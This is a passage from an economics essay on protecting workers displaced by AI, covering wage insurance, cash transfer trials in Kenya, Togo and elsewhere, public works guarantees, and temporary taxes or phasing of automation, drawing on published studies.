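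Hyman and colleagues found little sign that the insurance pushed people into unsuitable jobs. Eligible workers changed employers no more often than others, and the firms they joined typically paid about the same. Their own pay in the first full quarter was slightly higher, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 11%. The likely explanation is that wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so workers who were willing to accept less made up for it by going back sooner.

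### No new job, or no record of the old one

Wage insurance did not increase the share of people who ever found work. About 80% of workers just too young for it had found a job within four years, and the figure for eligible workers was almost the same. The other fifth would get nothing from the scheme. People who took longer to find work also received less, because the two-year payment period started when their unemployment benefit ran out if they were still out of work. If Helen's benefit had ended after six months and she had found her job after eighteen, she would have had only one year of payments, or $7,500.

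Marinescu would therefore pair the insurance with a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. A government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. Even in a milder slump, wage insurance would need to be combined with a decent unemployment benefit, because Helen has to pay her rent before she has a new wage to top up.

People with no earlier wage, such as Lena, have no drop in pay to insure. Self-employed workers can have one, but they could exaggerate it by understating what they earn now.

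Grace's call-centre employer in Nairobi would have a record of her $400 a month, but nobody records the $200 a month she makes selling clothes. Insurance that covered half the gap would owe her $100 a month. If she told officials that the stall earned nothing, they would owe her $200 and could not easily prove her wrong. If they paid only people who moved to another registered job, she would get nothing for the eighteen months she spent at the stall. A flat payment to registered staff who lose their jobs would not depend on what they earn next, but it would still leave out the traders who lost customers to Grace's stall.

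## Designing cash transfers for shocks

A cash transfer is money that a government or charity pays without requiring earlier contributions, so it can reach people insurance can't. Lena has no wage record, and the clothes sellers who lost customers to Grace's stall never paid into any scheme. Both could receive a transfer if officials knew who they were and how to pay them. Officials wouldn't have to establish whether a chatbot, a lost client or a slump had caused the loss. Many governments could build on existing systems. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues report that safety nets cover about 2.5 billion people, and that more than 120 low- and middle-income countries run cash transfer programmes.

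However, a flat payment does not vary with how much someone lost. Fifty dollars a month would add a quarter to what Grace earns from her stall, but it would replace less than 2% of Ana's old wage. A transfer can only give better-paid workers a basic minimum, with insurance on top.

Cash transfers have a good record in poor countries in ordinary times. A meta-analysis of 115 studies of 72 unconditional programmes found gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, according to Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*. Recipients ate better, owned more, kept more children in school and worked more. Helping people through a sudden loss is harder, and the results depend on how the payments work.

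### Monthly payments or a lump sum

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people money to spend as they like, has tried both in western Kenya. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of payment across 295 villages, assigned at random. GiveDirectly paid every adult in 195 of the villages and no one in the other 100.

| | Long-term | Short-term | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
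| Payment to each adult | $0.75 a day for 12 years | $0.75 a day for 2 years | About $500, in two instalments |
| Villages | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| Effect on local businesses after about two years | 25% more non-farm businesses, with nearly double the net revenue | Smaller | Similar to long-term, possibly larger |
| Effect on mental health | Improved | Improved | Improved less |

When the researchers surveyed the villages in late 2019, adults in all three groups had received roughly the same amount, but the groups differed in how the money had arrived and in what they still expected. Opening a shop takes a few hundred dollars at once, which the lump sum supplied. A family expecting ten more years of payments could also risk its savings on a shop, while one whose payments were about to stop had more reason to keep its savings. Total hours of work did not change in any group, but people moved from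 wage work to self-employment.

Those families received the money on top of their usual income. A dismissed worker's family has to spend it on food and rent first. The Brazilian workers who received lump sums on dismissal spent freely at first and then had to cut back. If an agency had $1,000 for Grace, it could send her $200 in each of the two months when she has no income, then the other $600 when she is ready to stock her stall. None of the Kenyan groups received that combination, so we can only guess that it would work better.

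### Paying everyone or only some

Alatas, Olken and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Program Beneficiaries* that dividing a budget equally can make political and practical sense. For example, a scheme that pays everyone may win more public support. Whether it is a good use of money depends largely on how many people the shock has hit.

Universal payments suit a drought much better than the closure of one employer. Suppose a district of 10,000 adults has $300,000 to spend. If a call centre's closure harms 1,000 of them, paying every adult $30 gets only $30,000 to the people harmed. Paying $300 each to 1,000 people on a list would get them $150,000 even if half the people listed had lost nothing, though the other 500 people harmed would receive nothing. If a drought harms 9,000 adults, universal payments get $270,000 to people who were harmed, and even a perfect list would add only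 $30,000.

Lists of recipients also go out of date. *Social assistance and idiosyncratic shocks* (Laws, 2016), a review for the British government, reports that programmes that attach conditions to payments generally cannot easily add a household that has just suffered a loss, or pay more to one already on the list. A register of poor families drawn up last year would leave out a clerk who was still employed then.

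Missing some people does less harm if the money spreads to them anyway. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-off GiveDirectly payments of about $1,000, or nine months' spending for a typical recipient, to over 10,500 households in rural Kenya. The charity used thatched roofs as a simple test of poverty, and about a third of households qualified. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages took part and varied how many did in each area, to see whether money spread to villages that got none.

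Eighteen months after the payments began, recipients were spending about 13% more than they would have otherwise. Households that received nothing also spent about 13% more, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar paid out raised local economic activity by about $2.50 over 29 months, while prices rose by 0.1% on average. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, though the random choice of villages limits how much this could have affected the results.

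Egger and colleagues suggest that prices hardly moved because many businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business saw only 1.9 customers an hour, so it could sell more without hiring anyone. A town that had just lost its call centre would probably also have shops with too few customers, and a payment to Grace would help the stalls where she buys her food. But the payment would let her keep up spending she would otherwise have cut, so her neighbours would avoid a loss and might not gain anything. The Kenyan money also came from donors outside the area, whereas the taxes that paid for a national scheme would reduce some people's spending.

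### Paying before the loss

A regular payment that is already running when a shock arrives needs no trigger. The Kenyan basic income trial became a test of this in 2020, when the pandemic lockdown coincided with the hungry season before the harvest. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, surveyed the villages by phone that May and June. In villages that received no money, 68% of people had gone hungry in the past month. The figure was 5 to 11 percentage points lower in villages that had received cash, and the difference was largest where payments were still arriving.

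The transfers protected recipients' food much better than their new businesses. Before the pandemic, recipients were more likely than non-recipients to run a non-farm business and made more profit from it. By the summer of 2020, most of these businesses were still open, but the extra profit had disappeared. Earnings from non-farm businesses had fallen by 71% even in the villages without payments. The same might happen in a town where many dismissed workers opened stalls, because customers would have less to spend.

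When forecasters can predict a disaster, an agency can pay people just before it happens. In July 2020 the United Nations sent about $53 by mobile phone to some 23,000 households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, days before severe flooding peaked. Ashley Pople, Dercon and co-authors reported in 2021 that households which received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on less costly terms. The agency had not chosen households at random, so some of the difference may come from which households received the money. The study also compared them with households that got no payment, so it doesn't show whether the same $53 would have helped less a month after the flood.

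Timing mattered greatly for some of the families in Egger's trial. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) later collected records of more than 100,000 births for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* Infant deaths fell by 48% among households that received cash around the time of a pregnancy or birth, and women in these households worked about half as many hours in the months around the birth. The effect faded quickly when the cash came more than three months from the birth. Families evidently could not keep the money until they needed it.

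Nobody can forecast the year AI will lead a call centre to close, but its managers usually know some weeks ahead. American law generally requires firms with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If that notice triggered a first payment, Joe would have received it before the second month, when he sold his car. A firm that stops hiring gives no notice, so Lena would get no early payment.

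### Cash or paid work

A government can offer a temporary, low-wage job to anyone who turns up, instead of cash. Only people without a better option will take it, so officials don't need to know what anyone earns. That would solve the problem that nobody records what Grace's stall takes in. If a public works scheme paid $5 a day, she could earn $125 a month for 25 days' work during the two months when she has no income. She would leave once the stall brought in $200 a month.

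India has run the best-known scheme of this kind. A 2005 law guaranteed each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Laura Zimmermann concluded in 2020 that the scheme worked mainly as a safety net, which people used when other work fell short. Esther Gehrke found in 2019 that farmers with access to it moved towards riskier but more profitable crops, just as the insured maize growers in Ghana invested more. A family can therefore benefit from the guarantee even if it never uses it.

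The guarantee can also raise private wages. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a reform that made the scheme's payments more reliable, rolling it out across areas in a random order. Karthik Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar reported in 2023 that the earnings of households in the scheme rose by 14%, with 86% of the gain coming from work outside the scheme. Because labourers had an alternative, they could turn down the worst-paid jobs. This would help people like Grace's neighbours, though wages would be under much more downward pressure in a town with hundreds of newly jobless clerks.

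The scheme has often fallen short of its promise. According to Puja Dutta and co-authors, 44% of the rural households that wanted work under the scheme in 2009–10 did not get any. In December 2025, Parliament replaced it with a scheme that promises 125 days of work but fixes the central government's allocation to each state, leaving states to pay for anything beyond it. Demand for the work rises in bad years, so a fixed allocation weakens the insurance when families need it most.

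Laws notes that public works also tend to exclude households with no adult fit for manual labour, often the poorest, and that fewer women take part. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme pays cash directly to households without a fit adult. The share of the programme's beneficiaries who sold assets in distress fell from 51% at the start to 34% by 2010, though families that suffered an illness or another severe shock still ended up worse off than other beneficiaries.

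Digging ditches is a poor match for a 52-year-old office administrator like Helen, and five days a week of it would leave her little time to look for a job. Some schemes in southern Africa have instead paid people to care for the sick at home or to look after small children. Clerks could do that work with some training, and AI can't easily take it over.

### Finding people by phone

Togo had no register of poor households when the pandemic began. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, a scheme that people joined by dialling a short code on a basic mobile phone. The system checked their details against the voter roll, which recorded occupations, and sent about $20 a month by mobile money to those who were informal workers in areas under restrictions. Women received slightly more than men.

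That method suited the capital, but the poorest people lived in the countryside. For a second phase, funded by GiveDirectly, researchers used satellite images to pick out the 100 poorest districts. They surveyed several thousand people about their spending and trained a program to recognise the patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The scheme paid the registrants whom the program estimated to be poorest.

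Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and co-authors tested the accuracy of Togo's phone-based targeting in *Nature* in 2022. It wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the alternatives Togo had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It excluded 9% to 35% more than a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register. It missed about half of the people it was meant to find, and anyone without a SIM card or a voter card could not register.

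The method may also miss people who have just lost their jobs. In a randomised trial of the scheme, the same group found from surveys that the payments had improved recipients' food security and mental health, but the recipients' phone data did not show these improvements. Phone records can separate people who have long been poor from those who have not, but they seem to be bad at detecting recent changes. A clerk dismissed last week would still use her phone like someone with a salary. Her former employer's payroll is a better way to find her, and phone registration would be more useful for traders who appear on no list.

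### An app that collects as well as pays

All these schemes send money one way. *Digital Safety Nets* (Karaivanov, Mojon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform closer to the help that villagers give each other, in which members pay in after good years and draw out after bad ones. The platform would hold contributions in locked accounts controlled by software, and could expel anyone who stops paying. To discourage false claims, it would give less help later to members who receive more now, the rule that Kinnan's results pointed to in Thai villages.

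The paper illustrates the locked accounts with two people who earn 54,000 and 42,000 baht and each deposit a quarter, or 13,500 and 10,500. The next year one earns 12,000 and the other 90,000. The one who earned 12,000 gets both deposits and lives on 36,000 baht.

In a simple model in which each person's income is equally likely to be high or low, saving alone achieves about 20% of the possible gain from full insurance. The platform achieves about 41%, even when members can hide income and leave. Karaivanov and colleagues also simulated the platform for 140 rural Thai households that had few relatives to turn to. They estimate that such a household with only savings would pay around 300,000 baht to join, about five times what a typical one spends in a year. That estimate depends on how much people dislike risk, and nobody has yet tried the platform in a village. Karaivanov and colleagues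 want it to work alongside existing public benefits.

The platform would do little for call-centre staff if they insured only each other. If both people in the example earned 12,000 baht in the second year, each would simply get their own deposit back, as they would from a savings account. The platform would therefore need members from many trades. A lasting loss would also undermine the rule that discourages false claims, because someone whose income never recovers has no good years in which to accept less.

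### When public help weakens private help

Dercon warned that public support can weaken private support. If a public payment covered most of the lucky farmer's bad years, membership in his village's group might be worth only $4 a year to him instead of $20. Refusing a neighbour $50 would then cost him $40 over ten years, so he would keep the money. In a model by Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, public insurance against shared shocks can weaken private help so much that people end up worse off.

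The evidence on whether public aid weakens private support is mixed. Laws cites a 2003 study by Dercon and Pramila Krishnan suggesting that food aid weakened risk-sharing in Ethiopian villages, but also a 2007 study of Mexico's main cash programme that found no such effect. Egger and colleagues ruled out large changes in the gifts that Kenyan households gave and received. In South Africa, Robert Jensen found that for every rand the state paid in old-age pensions, children living away from home sent their parents 25 to 30 cents less.

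These results seem compatible, since displacement is most likely when a public payment is regular, is expected to continue, and goes to people whom relatives already support. A South African pension fits that description, but a single payment from a charity doesn't. Any displaced money stays with the relatives who would have sent it. If Grace's sister sent her $25 less because Grace was receiving $100, Grace would still gain $75 and her sister, who may also be poor, would keep $25.

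When a shock hits many people at once, public aid has less private help to displace. In the drought-stricken villages of Burkina Faso, neighbours gave each other so little that aid could not have displaced much. Call-centre workers dismissed together would likewise have little help to give each other, but a husband who works as a nurse could still support his wife, and a transfer might displace some of that support. For Grace, the larger effect could be on the help she gives. If her salary paid her parents' bills and her nephew's school fees, a transfer would help her keep paying them.

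### Bridging a bad season and replacing a trade

A farmer who has lost a harvest mainly needs to eat until the next one. If his family needs $100 a month for four months, a payment of $400 is enough. If Grace never finds another office job, she loses $200 a month for as long as she works, or $48,000 over 20 years. The $1,000 that GiveDirectly gave to Kenyan families would cover five months of that loss. The 12-year basic income, at about $22.50 a month, would replace about a ninth of each month's loss.

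The results on hunger probably apply to AI job losses too, because a family that loses its wages needs food whatever the cause. The business gains are much less certain to apply, for the reason the pandemic exposed. A one-off payment could still help someone learn a new trade. In Uganda, groups of young people received grants worth about $375 per person, and for four years they earned more and did more skilled work than those who hadn't received them. The gains had largely faded after nine years because others had caught up, according to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026). In the 2020 lockdowns, twelve years after the grants, the men who had received them were again earning more than those who hadn't, this time by 22%.

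The American evidence on how cash transfers affect work is less encouraging. OpenResearch, a non-profit whose funders include OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. Another 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and co-authors reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced recipients' income, excluding the transfers, by about $1,500 a year and their labour-market participation by 2 percentage points. A later revision put the fall in participation at nearly 4 points. Recipients did not find better jobs, and their debts rose along with their savings, leaving them no wealthier overall.

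Most of the money still reached people as extra income, so this was not a failure. A payment of $1,000 a month would more than close the $600 gap in Joe's pay. But the trial suggests that someone who needs a new occupation will not get one from three years of cash alone. Cash for displaced workers would probably have to come with training, and only where there were jobs to train for.

In 2017 and 2018, Finland tested a basic income by paying €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen people who were already unemployed, and they kept the money if they found a job. In the second year, they worked about six days more than similar people on ordinary benefits. Finland had meanwhile changed the rules for ordinary benefits, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that recipients had to give up other benefits and so received less help in total.

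None of these trials selected people because a technology had ended their occupation, and none followed a town where hundreds of office workers lost their jobs together. They therefore can't show whether cash would keep the shops in such a town open, or whether people would use it to retrain or to wait for jobs that never came back. The largest new study, in Malawi, won't answer those questions either, because almost all the families it reaches will still have their farms. GiveDirectly is paying up to 230,000 adults there about $700 each, according to *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026). TIME (2026) reports that a randomised trial under way in the country is six times the size of the Kenyan study.

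## Slowing or phasing automation

Insurance and cash help people after they lose income, while slowing automation would spread the losses over more years. Fewer people would look for work at the same time, and more could retire or change trades before losing their jobs. Firms and their customers would wait longer for the savings, so economists have often seen slowing automation as giving up efficiency for fairness. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that it can also make an economy more efficient, because firms left alone automate too fast.

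### Why firms may automate too fast

Suppose one more round of automation costs Joe, a displaced worker, $100 now and brings him $110 in a year, after he moves into work that automation has made better paid. Firms compare present costs with future returns at the market interest rate. At 4%, $110 in a year is worth $105.80 today, so the change looks like a gain. But Joe has no savings and can borrow only on a credit card at 20%. At that rate, the $110 is worth $91.70 today, so for him the change is a loss.

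If a bank lent Joe $100 at 4%, he would repay $104 next year and be $6 better off, but banks rarely make such loans to people without a job. The argument for slowing automation therefore holds only if Joe can neither change trades at once nor borrow cheaply to get through the bad year. A government could solve the problem without slowing automation by giving every displaced worker enough cash. Beraja and Zorzi recommend a tax on automation for governments that can't do this.

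Their simulation starts with American routine jobs in 1980. Workers lose 18% of their productivity when they change occupation and cannot borrow, but they get unemployment benefits worth 40% of their wages. Without a tax, firms get halfway to their final level of automation in 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years, with a tax on automation investment that starts at about 5%, reaches about 7% within a decade and disappears by about year 25.

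The tax gives workers in the automated occupations the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, so the overall gain is 0.20%. Wage supplements could help displaced workers as much as the tax does, but they would cost $19,116 for the average displaced worker and about $1.1 trillion in all. Trade Adjustment Assistance, at its 2022 budget, would cost $27.6 billion on the same basis.

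The size of the gain from pacing automation is uncertain. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, twenty times the published figure. Their estimates are also for a slow change, in which the wage gap between automated and other occupations took 15 years to reach half its final size. They found larger gains when the gap opened faster, as it might with AI.

A more basic problem is that Joe may never get the $110. If AI also takes over the jobs that displaced workers would move to, he loses $100 and gets nothing back, and a loan would only leave him in debt. Slowing automation would still give him more years of pay, but the main argument for it would then be fairness.

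### When everyone looks for work at once

In the town with 500 dismissed call-centre workers and 50 openings a month, people wait about five months on average, so together they lose about 2,500 months of work. If the call centre instead dismissed 50 people a month, each could in principle move straight into a vacancy. The staff who stayed on would do work that chatbots could have done, but most of them would otherwise have been unemployed, so automating faster would not have freed them for other jobs. But the employer would have to pay the extra wages, so it would have no reason to agree.

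*Too fast to adjust* (2026) studies the same problem in retraining. It compares a slow path for generative AI, where adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, with a fast path, where it takes 4.4 years. On the fast path, displaced workers overload the retraining system, and some who would have retrained give up work for good. The fast path is better for welfare only if AI raises labour productivity by at least 7.2% at full adoption, and better for market output only if the gain is at least 12.0%. Forecasts differ so widely that AI might easily pass those thresholds or fall well short of them.

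If retraining places are scarce enough, many workers leave even when automation is slow, so faster automation does less additional harm. A government that slows automation without adding retraining places may therefore gain little.

### Other reasons for a temporary tax

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a robot tax can help the state support the workers robots replace. The state can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose it pays a generous supplement to clerks who earn $40,000 for 2,000 hours' work. An engineer who can earn $40,000 in 500 hours might cut her hours to claim it too, so the state has to keep the supplement small. A tax on robots raises the pay of the workers they replace, such as the clerks, relative to the engineer's. This makes her less inclined to cut her hours and lets the state pay the clerks a larger supplement.

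In the 2020 version of Rebelo and colleagues' model, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the first decade, 2.2% in the second and 0.6% in the third. After that it is zero, because the workers who could not change occupations have retired, and a lasting tax would weaken young people's reason to learn safer skills. This reasoning assumes young people know which skills are safe, which is doubtful with AI. Rebelo and colleagues also warn that every later government would be tempted to break the promise to end the tax and tax robots again.

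*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models AI under the same limits on income tax. According to its model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs, which could happen soon.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) avoids assumptions about how factories work and calculates a robot tax from the measured effect of robots on wages at each level of income. The published estimate is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). A draft from April 2022 gave 3.78% to 6.42%. Werning says that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The tax could fall as robots spread, because each extra robot then has less effect on wages.

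Lehr and Restrepo (2024) recommend a higher tax on automation in *Optimal Gradualism* because workers change jobs so slowly. They estimate that only 2.7% of Americans in routine jobs moved to undisrupted work each year. At that rate, half would still be in routine jobs after about 25 years. Routine workers' income fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and was projected to recover by 2025. They calculate that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, reduced gradually after that.

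Lehr and Restrepo apply the same method to trade. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in the two years from 1990, but they calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years after the reform began. Cutting them as fast as Colombia did would have made sense only if 20% of affected workers could move each year, and about 3% did.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worry instead that a technology may cause serious and irreversible harm, such as mass unemployment. They assume that AI has a 20% chance of turning out to be harmful, that the damage would be worth one to five times the output of each sector using it, and that half of those sectors could not stop using it. Waiting shows whether the harm is real, so the best path reaches full adoption only after about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to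 annual growth. If it adds 1.8 points, the best path takes nearly 60 years, because a more capable technology would do more damage. They advise treating these results with caution, and the 20% is a guess based on a survey of AI experts.

| Model | Why slow down | Policy it suggests | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | Tax of 5% to 7%, ending by year 25 | Workers' savings, and better pay later |
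| Rebelo and colleagues | Today's workers cannot retrain | Tax of 5.1%, falling to zero after three decades | Young people choosing safe trades |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen wage gaps | Tax of 1% to 3.7% | Measured effects of robots on wages |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Losses come early | Tax of 7.5% to 10% for a decade, then phased out | How slowly workers move |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Harm may be irreversible | Full adoption in 40 to 60 years | Assumed odds and size of the harm |

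The first four studies all support a small tax, and three of them support a temporary one. But all four use evidence from robots or routine jobs, mostly from before 2010, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* instead finds that American workers would do best if the government cut taxes on capital during the transition, though they would gain only 0.7% while business owners would gain 21.6%.

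### Taxes and what they would stop

Suppose a call costs a company $2.10 when a person answers it and $2.00 when a chatbot does. A 7.5% tax on the chatbot raises its cost to $2.15, so the company keeps its staff, and society gives up a saving of only 10 cents a call. If the chatbot costs 50 cents, the tax raises that to 54 cents and the company still automates. Small taxes cost society little because they stop only the automation that saves little. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing technical progress itself, because that would take away the 50-cent chatbot as well as the $2.00 one.

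This is a serious weakness if AI becomes much cheaper than people within a few years, because a tax high enough to have much effect would then have to be far above 5%. In the model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), stopping automation completely would take a tax of about 59%, which would raise no money because nobody would automate.

A tax on each automated job can also discourage automation when a tax on profits does not. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes firms that lose customers when they all replace staff. Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and replacing a worker saves a firm $20 but cuts spending in the market by $30. The firm bears $3 of the lost spending and gains $17 overall, while the ten firms together lose $10. A 40% tax on profits still leaves the firm $10.20 better off, so it replaces the worker. A tax of $27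 per automated job, equal to the loss the firm imposes on the others, would stop it. The example exaggerates the problem if the people who receive the savings spend them in the same market.

A tax on each automated job requires officials to know which jobs a firm has automated. New York State asks employers on its layoff notice form whether AI or automation played a part, and they have hardly ever ticked the box. Some American proposals would instead tax tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Tokens are easy to count, but the tax would apply both when a secretary drafts letters with AI and when a program replaces her.

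Governments have mostly avoided the problem of defining a robot by changing existing taxes. South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and the European Union considered a robot tax but did not enact one. Beraja and Zorzi note that American tax law currently favours automation, so the government could start by removing that advantage while workers adjust, without defining a robot or a chatbot for a new tax.

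### Notice periods and shorter hours

Notice gives workers time to search while they are still paid. A worker with a 25% chance of finding a job in any month has a 44% chance of finding one during 60 days' notice. If the monthly chance is 15%, that falls to 28%. In a study of Swedish layoffs, Jonas Cederlöf and co-authors compared workers just above and below 55, the age at which some agreements lengthen notice. Those entitled to more notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs, though workers produced less once they knew they were leaving.

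Employers can get around notice rules by dismissing people in small groups. Another way to make layoffs from automation more expensive, suggested by Beraja and Zorzi, is to require severance pay or higher payroll taxes after them. This would again require proof that automation caused the layoffs.

Under short-time work, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Suppose a chatbot takes over 20% of the work in a call centre of 300 people, each on $3,000 a month. If they all work 20% less and the government replaces half the lost pay, they earn $2,700 each and the government pays $90,000 a month. Dismissing 60 people and paying each a benefit of $1,500 would also cost $90,000 a month. But those benefits stop as people find jobs, while the short-time payments could continue for years because the work will not return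 to the staff.

Research on recessions points to the same problem. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's short-time work scheme saved many jobs after 2008, but that the effect disappeared when the payments stopped. The scheme also kept workers in weak firms when stronger firms nearby might have hired them. Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler found that short-time work prevented dismissals for longer in Switzerland, where firms were mostly waiting for customers to return.

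Short-time work with a time limit could still help the call centre. If 2% of its staff leave each month and it replaces none of them, it will be down to 240 people in about eleven months without dismissing anyone. Lena, who applied there, would lose out because the company would hire nobody during that time.

### Phasing and sector limits

A change that is slow nationally can still be sudden for the workers it affects, as it was for American telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with automatic switches in over half of its network, one city at a time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who started work after their city automated got other jobs, many of them in offices. Women who were operators when their city automated were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working ten years later. A policy that slows adoption across the country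 may therefore do little for a town whose only call centre closes all at once.

Governments can control the pace of automation most directly in their own offices. A tax agency with 1,000 clerks, 5% of whom leave each year, could phase in software that does a fifth of their work over about four and a half years without dismissing anyone. It could write that timetable into its contract with the supplier. The public would have to wait longer for the service to get faster, and the agency might pay for software before fully using it. Phased procurement would not protect clerks in private firms, and there is little evidence on how well it works.

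Sector limits reserve some work for people. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, which keeps attendants in work at the expense of drivers. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* describes a society in which people, not AI systems, do all the care work. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a temporary version, in which low-risk sectors may use a new technology freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. They show that such a rule can always improve on doing nothing, provided the regulator knows roughly where the harm would be greatest. The economist Joshua Gans disagrees with their emphasis on advance restrictions and finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards often works better. Liability is better suited to dangerous products than to lawful layoffs, for which firms owe no damages.

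### Steering AI towards tools that help workers

Governments could also try to influence what AI does rather than how fast it spreads. *Building pro-worker AI*, a Brookings paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, divides technologies into five kinds. Those that create new tasks for people are certain to make human skills more valuable, and automation is certain not to. The other three kinds make workers better at their current tasks, make machines better at theirs, or let less specialised people do expert work, and each could help or harm workers. The paper's nine recommended policies include prizes for useful tools, more equal taxes on hiring and equipment, and a say for workers in how firms use AI.

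It is hard to know in advance whether a tool will help workers or replace them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained most. An official would probably classify the assistant as helping workers. But with the same gain, a company with 300 agents and a fixed number of calls would need only 261 and might stop hiring novices. The tool helps workers only if cheaper service brings in more customers or the agents take on new work.

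Acemoglu does not expect government to manage this alone. At a Hamilton Project event, he called for a collective effort that would include changing what AI researchers choose to work on. Steering also takes time, and some of the layoffs it is meant to prevent may be only a few years away.

### Four objections to pacing

Delaying automation costs consumers money, but nobody knows how much. If AI eventually raises incomes by 1%, a year's delay costs a household on $50,000 about $500. If it raises them by 20%, the cost is $10,000. Poor countries could also lose access to expertise, since the World Bank's case for fast adoption there rests on shortages of teachers and other experts. A government can reduce these losses by taxing only the replacement of staff. An AI mathematics tutor on a basic phone would not be taxed in a village with too few teachers.

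Firms might also move the work abroad. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, asks of slowing AI, "how do you do that globally?", in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026). She prefers incentives for firms to retrain and redeploy staff, and has started an organisation to test them, funded by companies including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Her objection applies most to developing AI, which Lehr and Restrepo's results give little reason to slow anyway. It applies less to using AI in a hospital or a town hall, which cannot move abroad. Call centres can move easily, and an American company taxed on its own chatbot could hire a foreign firm to run one, unless the tax also applied to services bought from abroad.

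Any rule that applies only to automation would still have the problem of a blurred definition. Officials could use rules that don't need to define automation, such as required notice for all mass layoffs, or they could accept a rough tax that sometimes falls on useful tools. Such a tax is tolerable at a rate of 5% but much less so at 50%.

The last objection is that well-organised professions would use pacing to protect themselves. In early 2025, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a contract that bars fully automated terminals and raises their top hourly rate from $39 to $63 over six years. But Brookings reports that fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that workers in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to be unionised. Doctors and lawyers can also defend their work through licensing rules, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to loosen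 so that other workers can use AI to do more. An end date written into law would help stop these groups from using pacing to protect themselves, although each would lobby to extend it.

### Who would gain

Bargaining would mostly protect workers who already have good jobs. An economy-wide tax on automation would do more for office clerks, who have little bargaining power, and most for workers without savings, because they most need this year's pay. It would also protect web designers who could easily manage without help. Cash or a decent unemployment benefit would reach workers without savings more precisely, if the government can find them in time.

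Age matters as much as income. If Helen, the 52-year-old administrator, kept her old job for ten more years, she could be close to retirement when it ended. Young people gain from a tax that keeps firms hiring beginners, but lose when firms shrink by not replacing people who leave.

The poorest people in the world have no savings, benefits or cheap credit, so in principle the argument about the $110 applies most strongly to them. But few of them have jobs that AI can do, and a Kenyan tax on automation would not reach the American retailer that employs Grace through a call centre in Nairobi. An American tax might, if it covered the retailer's chatbots. It could keep Grace in her job for a few more years, and also protect the clothes sellers whose customers she would take if she lost it, though American politicians would be unlikely to design the tax with these Kenyans in mind.

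## Deciding who pays when losses are large and shared

When 500 call-centre workers in one town each lose $3,000 a month, the town's wages fall by $1.5 million a month. The workers could share that loss among themselves, but this wouldn't reduce the total, so someone outside the group has to take on part of it. That could be capital owners, taxpayers in general, later generations who repay what a government borrows now, or people in other countries.

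If a government doesn't decide who pays, the workers bear most of the loss and the rest falls on people and companies connected to them. Joe's landlord waits for the rent, his card company writes off part of his debt, and his sister lends him money she had saved for something else. None of them agreed to insure him, and some of them would have several people asking for the same help at once.

### What AI could do to American public finances

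In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate how four versions of an AI economy would change American federal debt. That debt is now about 101% of annual national output (GDP), and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that it will reach 175% in thirty years.

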